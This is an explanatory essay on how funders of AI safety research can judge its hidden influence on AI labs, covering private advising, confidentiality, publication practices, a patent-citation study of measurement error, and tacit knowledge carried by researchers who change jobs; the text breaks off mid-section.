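# Detecting the Hidden Influence of Safety Research Inside Secretive AI Labs

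## How safety research shapes labs without leaving a public record

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A few companies, known in the field as labs, train the most capable systems. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs have their own safety teams, but nonprofits and universities do much of the research, funded by foundations, donors and public bodies. Much of this outside work can help only if a lab uses it, so its funders will eventually want to know whether any lab has.

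Safety research sometimes leaves a documentary trace, which is public written evidence that it influenced a lab. The lab may cite a paper, thank an outside researcher or write a recommendation into its safety policy. Often there is no such trace. For example, a grantee (the researcher or organization that the funder pays) may report that it advised a lab in private and that the lab then changed how it tests its models. If the grantee has promised to keep the advice confidential and the lab has said nothing, the funder can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

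Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) contains a mild real example. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage a transition to superintelligent AI, asked donors for $3.9 million and mentioned "some advising of companies on model spec" when describing its research on AI character. A model spec is a lab's document setting out how its models should behave. The appeal does not name the companies or say whether any of them changed its spec. Longview and Coefficient Giving, which recommend organizations to donors in their networks, had evaluated and endorsed Forethought, but donors could not tell from an endorsement of the whole organization what that particular advice achieved.

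### Hearing, believing, acting

Influence means a difference that a grantee's work made to what a lab believed, decided or did. It is almost always a contribution, meaning that the work was one of several causes. Any claim of influence depends on a counterfactual, or what the lab would have done without the grantee's work. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so a funder has to infer it from what the lab was already planning, what other people were telling it and what its competitors were doing at the time.

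People say "we influenced the lab" about at least four different outcomes: the lab heard the idea, the lab believed it, the lab acted on it, or the lab would not have acted without it. The claim can be true of one outcome and false of the next, and the funder usually cares most about the last.

Rohin Shah, who heads the team at Google DeepMind that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, gave an unusually clear example in a December 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google. Asked which outside research had been most useful to the company, he picked work on monitoring AI systems by Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and said its first paper on the subject had influenced him quite a lot. He also said that the company had always planned to take the basic step of monitoring its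 systems. So Redwood changed how a senior person thinks about monitoring, and very likely how the company will go about it, but the company would have monitored its systems anyway. A funder who asked Shah whether the work influenced him would hear yes, but would hear no if they asked whether it was the reason the company monitors its systems.

The same interview gives a good example of contribution. Shah named a group of papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning. He said he couldn't point to any one of them as a big deal, but together they had built a fairly good literature, and he had learned from some of their numbers. Anyone who funded one of those papers paid for a share of something useful, though even Shah couldn't say how large a share.

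A lab may also act on an idea long after hearing it, and for a reason other than the research. Outside researchers kept publishing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and took them as proof that labs were bad at controlling their models. Shah says Google DeepMind had not even tried to stop jailbreaks at that point, because its models were too weak for misuse to be much of a concern, and that it is trying now because its models have become stronger. Someone who had funded the early jailbreak research and then saw the new defences would be strongly inclined to credit the research, but by Shah's account would be wrong.

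A grantee may also fully persuade a lab and still see no action. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, summarizes Shah's view as being that the bottleneck is implementation, not ideas. A lab has to produce one set of model weights that satisfies roughly a hundred constraints at once, and a change meant to improve safety can break something unrelated. The company could do many things for safety, but only a few at any given time.

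Even if a lab would have adopted a check without the grantee's work, that work may have led the lab to adopt it sooner. If the lab adopts the check in January instead of October, the grantee's contribution is the nine extra months it is in use. Those months could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the lab releases during them.

### Private advising

A hidden channel is a route by which influence reaches a lab without leaving a public record. Private advising is the most formal hidden channel. It usually starts with an agreement that the lab will share some nonpublic information and the adviser will keep it secret. Without that information, the advice would be worth little. The adviser then writes a memo or sits in on a meeting. Someone on the lab's staff takes the recommendation to whoever makes the decision, who weighs it against other considerations, and some version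 of it may end up in a procedure. The whole process is recorded, but only in the lab's and the adviser's files.

Redwood Research states on its website that it advises AI companies, "including Google DeepMind and Anthropic", on assessing and reducing risks from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The advice itself is not public, so readers cannot tell what Redwood recommended or which recommendations the labs accepted. Some of Redwood's work with labs has been made public, including a paper with Anthropic and a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but a funder who judged the advising by these would see only what both sides were willing to publish.

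If the lab eventually publishes a policy that the advice shaped, the policy may not name the adviser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, quotes one in which the company says it keeps up with the field partly by talking to other developers, academics, officials and civil society groups. The quoted passage names none of them, so a funder could not tell from it whether an adviser they supported was among them. Advice that stops a lab from doing something leaves even less of a record, because labs rarely write a policy document about a plan they dropped.

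Advisers have their own secrecy rules. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes its rules in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, covering relationships with labs, policy work and funding as well as technical material. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. METR also warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because a denial helps others work out by elimination what they do have access to. A "no comment" from such an organization therefore gives a funder no evidence either way, and many of the people the funder might ask don't know the answer.

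Some arrangements put part of the record in public. METR's pilot exercise in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI produced a private report for each company and a public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could approve which nonpublic evidence went into the public report, but METR gave them no editorial control. The public report assesses risk, so a funder could not learn from it what any company changed after reading its private report.

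### Conversations with staff

Conversations require no contract and leave less of a record than contracted work. For example, an outside researcher might argue a point over lunch with someone at a lab. The staff member later agrees and repeats the argument in their own words at a planning meeting. A colleague who wasn't at the lunch then builds it into a proposal, and the outside researcher isn't listed as an author. Nobody wrote down the original argument, and its attribution is lost when the staff member repeats it.

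Trying to persuade lab staff can be a large part of an outside researcher's job. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, describes spending lots of time on this in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), and notes that he can say most of his "spicy things" privately to the people who need to hear them. He makes specific requests and sees how people respond, which puts the grantee in a better position to judge this influence than the funder, who sees neither the request nor the response. The grantee may still misjudge it, since Shlegeris acknowledges that people who work this way have had substantial problems with supposed allies who turned out not to share their aims.

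The grantee may also never learn whether the lab used their work. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris reports that the lab researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. Employers will often let researchers say that they liked an idea, but often won't let them say that they used it in training the next model.

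Labs also influence outside research. Shah's main advice to outside researchers is to ask someone at a company, before starting a project, whether the result would be useful. Suppose the staff member asks for a certain kind of test, the researcher builds it, and the lab uses it. The researcher will tell their funder, accurately, that a lab adopted their work, but the lab wanted the test before the researcher had thought of it. Whether the lab would have built the test itself depends on whether it had anyone free. It may well not have, since Shah says a company can make only a few safety changes at once.

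### Researchers who change jobs

Anyone can see a researcher leave a grantee for a lab, but the knowledge they bring with them is harder to see. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot write down fully. An experienced researcher may know which results to distrust, or notice that a test is measuring the wrong thing, without being able to give a rule for it.

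Safety research can influence a lab through the people the lab hires. A funder pays for a fellowship or a post at a nonprofit, where a researcher develops judgement about experiments over a year or two. A lab then hires the researcher. Some months later, the researcher looks over a colleague's experiment and tells the colleague to run it again, which keeps a misleading result from reaching the people deciding on a release. Nothing after the hiring produces a public document, and the researcher's judgement was never written down.

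Labs' hiring preferences may be making this channel even less visible. Shah said his team's needs had shifted over the previous year or two towards people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", and away from people who want to work out the ideal approach and write a paper about it. Such hires can change a lab's practice considerably without publishing anything.

Counts of papers mostly miss this kind of influence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the output of five leading AI companies with that of leading universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI. Because such a comparison sorts papers by institution, someone who published first at a university and then at a lab would appear on both sides, and the count wouldn't show what they had brought to the lab.

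The effect of a grant on a lab is hard to estimate for two reasons. The researcher might have joined the lab without the funder's money, and if the lab had not hired this researcher, it would have hired someone else, perhaps someone nearly as good. A funder that takes credit for everything a former grantee does at a lab ignores both.

### Unpublished internal work

Influence through a lab's internal work often begins with something public. For example, a team at the lab might read an outside paper, rebuild the method on the lab's own models and find that half of it works. The team then writes up the results in an internal document and changes how the lab monitors its systems. Unless the team also publishes its work and cites the outside paper, the record of that influence stays inside the lab.

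Labs restrict what their staff may publish, but this doesn't seem to be the usual reason safety research goes unpublished. *On closed door AI safety research* (2025), which draws partly on conversations with current and former lab employees, is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. Its best guess is that most of the explanation is ordinary, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the many improvements too small to bother publishing. Small improvements to an outsider's method are also what one would expect to find inside a lab which that outsider's research had influenced.

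Ideas also spread between labs. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said in the same post that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help labs located near one another. So a grantee's idea can enter one lab through a paper and then reach a second through friends of the first lab's staff, by which point it looks like the first lab's own.

Shlegeris estimates that having a lab's private information would currently be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says that the lab staff he asked gave a similar median answer. If that is right, outsiders are not far behind on information that helps a well-connected researcher make AI go well. But they may never learn where a technique came from, even if the technique itself becomes common knowledge within months. Shlegeris also singles out alignment training, and how labs deal with the problems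 that come up in it, as the most important area where employees know much more than outsiders, and this is where a funder of safety research would most want to look. Even staff see only part of it, since labs keep some information in compartments. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. He expects the leading lab to become more opaque as AI progress speeds up.

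### What staff may not say

The obvious remedy is to ask someone who was there. Contracts and trade-secret law limit what that person can answer.

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee or adviser promises not to disclose what the lab treats as confidential, which usually includes unreleased models, training methods, test results and plans. The promise normally continues after the job ends. Trade-secret law applies even where a contract has gaps. In the United States and the European Union, it protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who discloses it without permission, and in the United States deliberate theft of a trade secret can also be a crime.

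Neither rule forbids an employee to praise a published paper, and Shah praised several. But the funder needs a statement like "after the memo in March we stopped training on that data", which reveals what the lab trains on. Employees can't credit research with a change without disclosing the change, which is often secret. Whistleblower laws don't help much, because they cover reports of wrongdoing, and a lab does nothing wrong by taking good advice. Trade-secret law does usually leave people free to use their general skill and experience in a new job, which is part of why tacit knowledge can move between employers when documents can't.

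In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and broke it, could lose vested equity likely worth millions of dollars. After Piper's reporting, OpenAI released some former employees from the agreement, but few of them confirmed this publicly, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Because the agreement had barred staff from acknowledging it, outsiders could not easily tell who was free to talk.

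A ban on criticism biases a funder's evidence, which is worse than only reducing it. A former employee under such a ban can still say that a lab listened to outside advice, but not that it ignored good advice. A funder who adds up what former staff are willing to say will therefore conclude that labs listen more than they do.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A funder who treats missing evidence as missing influence will cut the grantees that work mainly through these channels and change how the others behave. A nonprofit that loses a grant for having too few papers will write more papers the next year and spend less time advising, even though the advising may have been doing more good.

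A funder that takes private claims on trust may credit grantees with influence they never had. A grantee with real influence and a duty of secrecy will say that it advised a lab, that the lab changed something, and that it can't share more, but a grantee whose one friendly call led nowhere can say the same. The second grantee may even believe its claim, since lab staff are mostly polite and have little reason to write back months later to say that they dropped the idea.

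Suppose ten grantees claim that their research influenced a lab without leaving a public record, and the claim is true of four. Paying all ten for their influence would reward six who had none, and paying nobody would abandon the four who had some. With only the claim to go on, a funder can only guess who is who, because all ten can make it equally easily. The funder needs evidence that the four could produce more easily than the six.

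## Publications and citations as evidence

A funder who wants evidence of influence will usually start with publications. They are free to read, they carry a date, and their authors normally list the work they drew on. But labs don't publish everything they do, and what they publish may not cite the outside research that helped them most.

### What labs hold back

*On closed door AI safety research*, by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is the most direct inquiry into what labs keep to themselves. The author searches for labs' publication policies, reports answers from four unnamed people (two who had left OpenAI and two at Anthropic), and cites public remarks by three others who have worked at OpenAI.

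Accounts conflict on how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work, which he said focuses on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI does publish most of its research relevant to human extinction, though he added that he may be better than most at ignoring pushback. Both could be right, if OpenAI publishes its work on extreme risks but not its everyday safety engineering. Steven Adler, who has left the company, met pushback on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the past few years, especially for a paper that describes a problem without a solution.

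That last remark matters to a funder because an outside researcher who shows a lab a flaw it can't yet fix may have influenced it a great deal, but the lab would be reluctant to write about it.

The two people at Anthropic gave a more positive account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers are "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the work of writing it up. For Google DeepMind, the post relies on a newspaper report rather than its own interviews.

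The author warns that the inquiry was neither thorough nor balanced because time and contacts were limited, and calls parts of the post speculative. One of the four sources was describing a team that OpenAI has since disbanded. Four accounts are too few for a funder to tell whether labs hold back a tenth of their safety research or most of it.

The newspaper report came from the Financial Times in April 2025. According to the post's summary, Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic", and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding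 AI research for competitive advantage*, the sources also said that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The embargo may not affect much safety research, since it covers only papers the company considers strategic. But where it does apply, a funder who reviews a one-year grant on the day it ends will miss any citations the embargo has delayed.

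Publishing still seemed to be hard at Google DeepMind in January 2026. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) mentions that safety researchers its author knows there seem to report difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but it agrees with what the Financial Times heard.

Labs have also tried to control what outsiders publish about them. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people who knew of the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would expose trade secrets. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had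 made a similar promise.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said evaluators it has already worked with can choose what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

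This directly affects the evidence for the grantees who are evaluators. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information labs treat as intellectual property can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A passage explaining how a lab changed its training after an evaluator's warning would contain both, so it would be an obvious candidate for cutting.

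In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described a protest by Google DeepMind staff in London against a ban on disparaging the company, which many of them had accepted as a condition of employment. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it has changed new hires' contracts. The ban covers public criticism, not research papers, but like OpenAI's old exit agreement, it discourages staff from correcting a published account that is too favorable.

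### Why safety research goes unpublished

The most likely reasons that labs leave work unpublished are innocent. They have too little time, or the improvements are too small to publish. *On closed door AI safety research* adds that teams under pressure use a result internally long before they write it up, and that labs have high standards for what they publish under their name.

Labs also sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A safety technique developed at one lab may make a competitor's models more capable. Details of a successful jailbreak would help people misuse a public model. Publishing an early result might cause a false alarm. Some researchers also worry that training models on papers about misbehaving AI will make the models more likely to misbehave.

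The post focuses on less innocent motives, which it calls "safety hoarding". A lab might want to be the only company with a safe product. It might also stay quiet about a technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. The author offers these as possible incentives and has only anecdotes to show that labs act on them. The best evidence comes from another industry. The post describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people at self-driving car companies regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge.

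A funder can seldom find out why a lab didn't publish a particular result, but the reason determines which grantees look worse than they are. When staff lack time, they don't write up small practical improvements, so a grantee who supplies practical methods loses credit. A grantee who finds unsolved problems loses credit when a lab holds back papers about them for fear of embarrassment.

### Counting papers

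The amount of safety research a lab publishes is weak evidence of how much it uses, including research from outside the lab. Two counts illustrate this.

| Lab | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025, in Strauss and colleagues | Items in the lab's own listings up to 2025, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 233 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 59 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 86 |

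Both columns cover all research, not only safety. Google DeepMind published about 15 times as much as OpenAI in one count and four times as much in the other. Most of the difference between the counts comes from what each treats as a publication. Strauss and colleagues combined a database of research papers with material from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, and split each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The 2026 count took blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts only in 2023. Its author says the analysis's biggest fault is treating such different items as equal.

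Citation totals are no more reliable. The database that Strauss and colleagues used contained no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those separately. They also note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's other work.

Counting only safety papers doesn't solve the problem. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers with an author at one of five companies, over a little more than five years. The 2026 analysis used a language model to identify safety items by their titles, and found that their share had fallen steadily at Anthropic while rising at OpenAI. But the author concedes that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as ever, while the people who build its products have started to publish more.

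Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that public AI research declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini models. Either way, it could have been using more outside safety research while publishing less. A team that has moved from writing papers to shipping a product needs methods that work, and has less time to write about where it got them. A lab can also publish a paper on a safety method that it never applies to its products.

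### Checking citations against what managers say

Citations look more promising than counts, because a citation connects a particular piece of outside research to a particular lab. Nobody seems to have measured how many real connections citations miss for AI labs, but economists have faced the same problem with patents. A patent lists earlier patents and publications related to the invention, and researchers have used these lists for decades to trace how university science reaches companies.

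Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism*, checked patent citations against what companies said about themselves. They used the Carnegie Mellon Survey, which in 1994 asked managers of industrial research labs in the United States, among other things, what share of their lab's projects over the previous three years had used public research, such as findings from universities and government labs. They then found the patents that these labs had applied for between 1991 and 1993. Because a large firm can have several labs, they assigned a patent to a lab only if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of it. This gave them 676 labs, which received about 11 patents a year on average.

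The two measures agreed well across whole industries, with a correlation of 0.87 between the managers' answers and the share of patents citing public research, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Biotechnology managers, for example, reported heavy use of public research, and biotechnology patents cited a lot of it. For individual labs, the correlations between the survey and the various citation measures were between 0.14 and 0.23, and they were even lower among labs in the same industry. Citations were therefore a good guide to which industries relied on public research but a poor guide to which labs did, which is what someone who funds AI safety research needs to know.

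### The error model

Roach and Cohen use a simple model to describe what goes wrong. Let k be the true flow of knowledge from public research into a lab. It has two parts:

k = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂

X₁ stands for the kinds of flow that citations reflect, such as reading a published paper. X₂ stands for the kinds they don't reflect, such as a conversation with a paid consultant. The βs are weights for how much each kind adds to the total. Citations, written here as c, follow a different formula:

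c = β₁X₁ + γP + v

X₂ has dropped out. P has come in, and stands for habits of patenting and citing that have nothing to do with how much the lab learned. A firm that expects lawsuits, for example, may cite everything it can find to make its patents harder to challenge. The weight γ is the effect of such habits on the number of citations, and v is random noise. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the error:

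c − k = γP − β₂X₂ + v

Roach and Cohen call the β₂X₂ part an error of omission, in which knowledge reached the lab but no citation reflects it. The γP part is an error of commission, in which a citation exists for some reason other than knowledge reaching the lab.

Researchers who use citations usually assume that the random noise, v, is the only error. That noise cancels out over enough cases, but an error of omission doesn't, because it grows with the hidden flow. A funder who collects more citations will get a more precise figure for X₁ but no information about X₂.

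### What citations caught and missed

Nobody can observe k directly, so Roach and Cohen treated the managers' answers as a second imperfect measure of it and tested both measures against the same list of factors. A factor linked only to the managers' answers suggests an omission, and one linked only to citations suggests a commission. They tested citations to other patents and citations to publications such as journal articles, and citations to publications did better throughout. The table gives the results for publications.

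| Factor | Linked to managers' reports of using public research? | Linked to citations to publications? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from publications, conferences and informal contact | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from consulting, contract research and joint research | Yes | No |
| Public research suggested new projects | Yes | Yes |
| Public research helped complete existing projects | Yes | No |
| Spending on applied research | Yes | Yes |
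| Spending on basic research | Yes | No |
| General habit of citing heavily | No | Yes, more citations |
| Reliance on secrecy to protect inventions | No | Yes, fewer citations |

The most important omission for a funder is consulting, which ranks among the most important routes from public research to industry in the survey's other results. Consultants mostly talk, and their clients may keep any written reports private, which leaves nothing to cite.

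The result for existing projects has a different explanation. A patent describes what is new about a product and often omits the methods the firm used to develop it. If a university's technique helped the engineers solve a problem, the technique doesn't appear in the finished product, and nobody cites it.

Citations only weakly reflected even what labs learned through open channels. When learning from publications, conferences and informal contact was one standard deviation (a typical difference between labs) more important to a lab, the managers' measure rose by 183%, but citations to publications rose by only 17%.

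After allowing for the other factors, Roach and Cohen still found that labs with more citations to publications tended to report more use of public research, so citations were useful evidence. But a lab's citations could be low either because it had learned little or because it had learned a lot from consultants.

To estimate how much citations miss, they took the part of the managers' answers that citations could not predict and tested whether it helped explain how innovative each lab was. They measured innovation by a lab's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited. The unpredicted part had about as large an effect as the citations. They conclude that citations alone may substantially underestimate the influence of public research on industrial research, "perhaps by half". *Measuring Knowledge Flows from Public Research* (Roach, 2011), an earlier version of the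 analysis presented at a National Academies workshop, covered 598 labs and had much the same result.

Roach and Cohen describe this calculation as illustrative, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Their measure of innovation is itself based on patent citations, which probably makes citations look like a better predictor than they are. They also left out labs with no patents, where citations would have detected nothing. But the estimate relies on managers, who may forget where an idea came from or overstate their use of university science because it sounds good. Roach and Cohen don't claim that the survey is the more accurate measure.

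### Two equal grantees

A funder cannot make up for the missing half of citations by doubling every count, as an invented example shows.

Suppose grantee A publishes a lot and advises little, and has had 10 units of visible influence and 2 units of hidden influence on labs. Grantee B mostly advises, and has had 2 visible units and 10 hidden ones. For simplicity, we set every β to 1 and ignore noise and citing habits.

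| | Visible (X₁) | Hidden (X₂) | True influence (k) | Citations (c) | Citations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Grantee B | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |

The grantees have had equal influence, but A has five times as many citations as B. A funder who divided $1.2 million in proportion to citations would give A $1 million and B $200,000, although their equal influence would justify $600,000 each. Citations miss half of the combined influence, so doubling them gives the right total of 24, but A's count is still five times B's. An average correction could therefore help someone estimate what a whole field has achieved, but not choose between A and B.

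Now suppose that A's work is popular at a lab whose researchers cite generously, and that this adds 3 citations. A's count rises to 13 while B's stays at 2, so the ratio is now 6.5 to 1, although neither grantee has had any more influence.

### Citations without influence

Those three extra citations are errors of commission. Economists suspected such errors before Roach and Cohen measured them. Roach and Cohen cite two studies from 2002 as grounds for thinking patent citations are noisy. Agrawal and Henderson studied how knowledge leaves the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty surveyed inventors. The inventor survey showed errors of commission, in which citations record flows of knowledge that never happened.

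Inventors don't choose all the references in their patents. Government patent examiners add more than 40% of the references to earlier patents, according to research that Roach and Cohen cite, and an inventor can hardly have learned from a patent that an examiner found afterwards. Examiners add fewer than 10% of the references to publications, which may be one reason to trust those more. But when Roach and Cohen removed the examiners' additions from a later set of patents, citations to patents did not become a better measure, so those additions can't be the whole problem.

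The firms' own habits had larger effects. Labs that cited one standard deviation more heavily in general made 70.5% more citations to public research publications, with no matching rise in how much public research their managers said they used. Labs that relied one standard deviation more on secrecy made 12.2% fewer such citations.

Labs that employed more scientists with doctorates cited more publications than their reported use of public research would predict. Roach and Cohen suspect this is because universities train people to cite generously. They also acknowledge that scientists may know better than their colleagues where an idea came from, in which case the managers' answers understate that use.

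Errors of commission made little difference to the estimate of innovation, and Roach and Cohen worry more about omission. A funder comparing two grantees should take commission more seriously, because the grantees may have worked with different labs. A grantee who mainly influences a lab that cites freely will look better than one who mainly influences a secretive lab, even if both labs learned the same amount.

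### From patents to AI labs

The finding about private channels probably applies to AI labs too, because its cause isn't specific to patents. A consultant to a chemical company and an adviser to an AI lab both pass on knowledge in confidential conversations. The finding about existing projects should also apply. If a lab uses a grantee's test to track down a fault during training, the announcement of the finished model may well not mention the test. A grantee whose paper starts a new line of research at the lab is much more likely to be cited.

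It is harder to tell whether citations reflect informal conversations. Roach and Cohen grouped informal contact with publications and conferences because managers who rated one highly tended to rate the others highly too. Citations reflected these channels as a group, but they might not reflect a conversation between two people who never exchanged a paper.

Patent citations help to define the limits of a legal claim, while researchers cite earlier work in their papers to say what they built on. A citation in a lab's paper should therefore be better evidence of influence than one in a patent, especially as lawyers and examiners play no part in choosing it. But researchers also have reasons to cite work they didn't use, such as pleasing a reviewer or a friend.

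The larger difference is that Roach and Cohen studied labs that had patents, so every lab had at least some citations to count, whereas an AI lab can change how it trains or monitors a model without publishing anything about it. Citations may well miss more than half of the outside influence on AI labs for that reason. But nobody has measured the share for AI labs, and the estimate of a half comes from innovation in the early 1990s, not decisions about safety.

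The study would also be hard to repeat for AI. It needed hundreds of labs to separate the effects of consulting, secrecy and citing habits, and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Even with 676 labs, the results varied by industry. Citations to publications tracked the managers' answers in biomedicine, chemicals, and computing and telecommunications, but not in machinery or electrical equipment. The result for computing is mildly encouraging for AI.

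Roach and Cohen recommend that researchers who use citations also measure private relationships. Their preliminary analysis suggests that joint papers by academics and company staff could serve as a public measure, since such papers seem to go along with consulting and other private contact. Redwood Research, for example, has written a paper with Anthropic and also advises it. But joint papers won't reveal most grantees' private relationships, because Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between AI companies and the universities they studied.

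A funder can also look at how a lab's paper cites a grantee's work. A statement that the lab ran the grantee's test on its own model is strong evidence that the lab used the work. A mention in a list of related papers is weak evidence, since authors can fill such a list from titles and abstracts. How much a missing citation should count against a grantee depends on how the work would have reached labs. If the grantee published a method in an area where labs regularly publish, and no lab has cited it after two years, the funder has some reason to doubt that labs use it. The funder should not expect a citation if the grantee advised a lab under a confidentiality agreement.

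## Career moves as evidence

A funder can often see a grantee's researchers go to work for a lab, even when the grantee's advice leaves nothing to cite. These moves are easy to count because people announce new jobs and list their employers online. They are also useful evidence because people know things that papers leave out, and researchers in other fields have shown how much this can matter. But a move alone doesn't show whether the lab learned anything from the person it hired.

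### Why written instructions weren't enough

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who argued that people know more than they can put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins applied it to research, and argues in *The TEA Set* (1974) that even algebra depends on it. A teacher can tell a pupil to get all the x's on one side, but nobody tells the pupil that x means the same in chalk as in print. A list of these unstated rules would never end, so someone can learn every written rule and still be unable to do the work.

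Collins's main example was the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. It wasn't especially difficult or expensive to build, and someone who had already built the basic version could build another in a few days. A laser is a good test of whether a laboratory has learned a technique, because it either works or doesn't. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique.

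Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, using sources that included unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Collins counted 12 links that carried useful information, and four of them involved someone working at the other laboratory for a period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

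In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the written sources left out the length of one wire. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The long wire had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current), so the laser wouldn't work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't normally show wire length.

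The experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to each other could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

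Contact didn't guarantee that anything useful passed, either. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the detail they needed. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins left unproductive visits out of his 12 links, so a funder who counts every meeting or move as a transfer would be including the kind of contact he excluded.

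Collins admits that the laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. AI safety is also new and largely experimental, but its researchers can share their code, which contains many of the small decisions a paper omits. A lab may therefore need less personal contact to repeat an outside experiment than the laser builders did. It is less clear that code helps with judgement, such as knowing which result to distrust.

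The problem can also last a long time. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and stresses the importance of personal contact between scientists.

### Engineers who changed firms

Economists and management researchers have tried to measure what knowledge people take with them when they change jobs, mostly using patents. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of the engineers who held them. Later patents were unusually likely to build on local inventions in some regions, particularly Silicon Valley, where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away.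 This is consistent with engineers taking knowledge with them, but regions differ in many other ways that might also explain the pattern.

In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) searched for engineers who had patented for a semiconductor firm in the United States and later for one in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after removing doubtful cases, such as people with common names. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents, which contained 572 citations.

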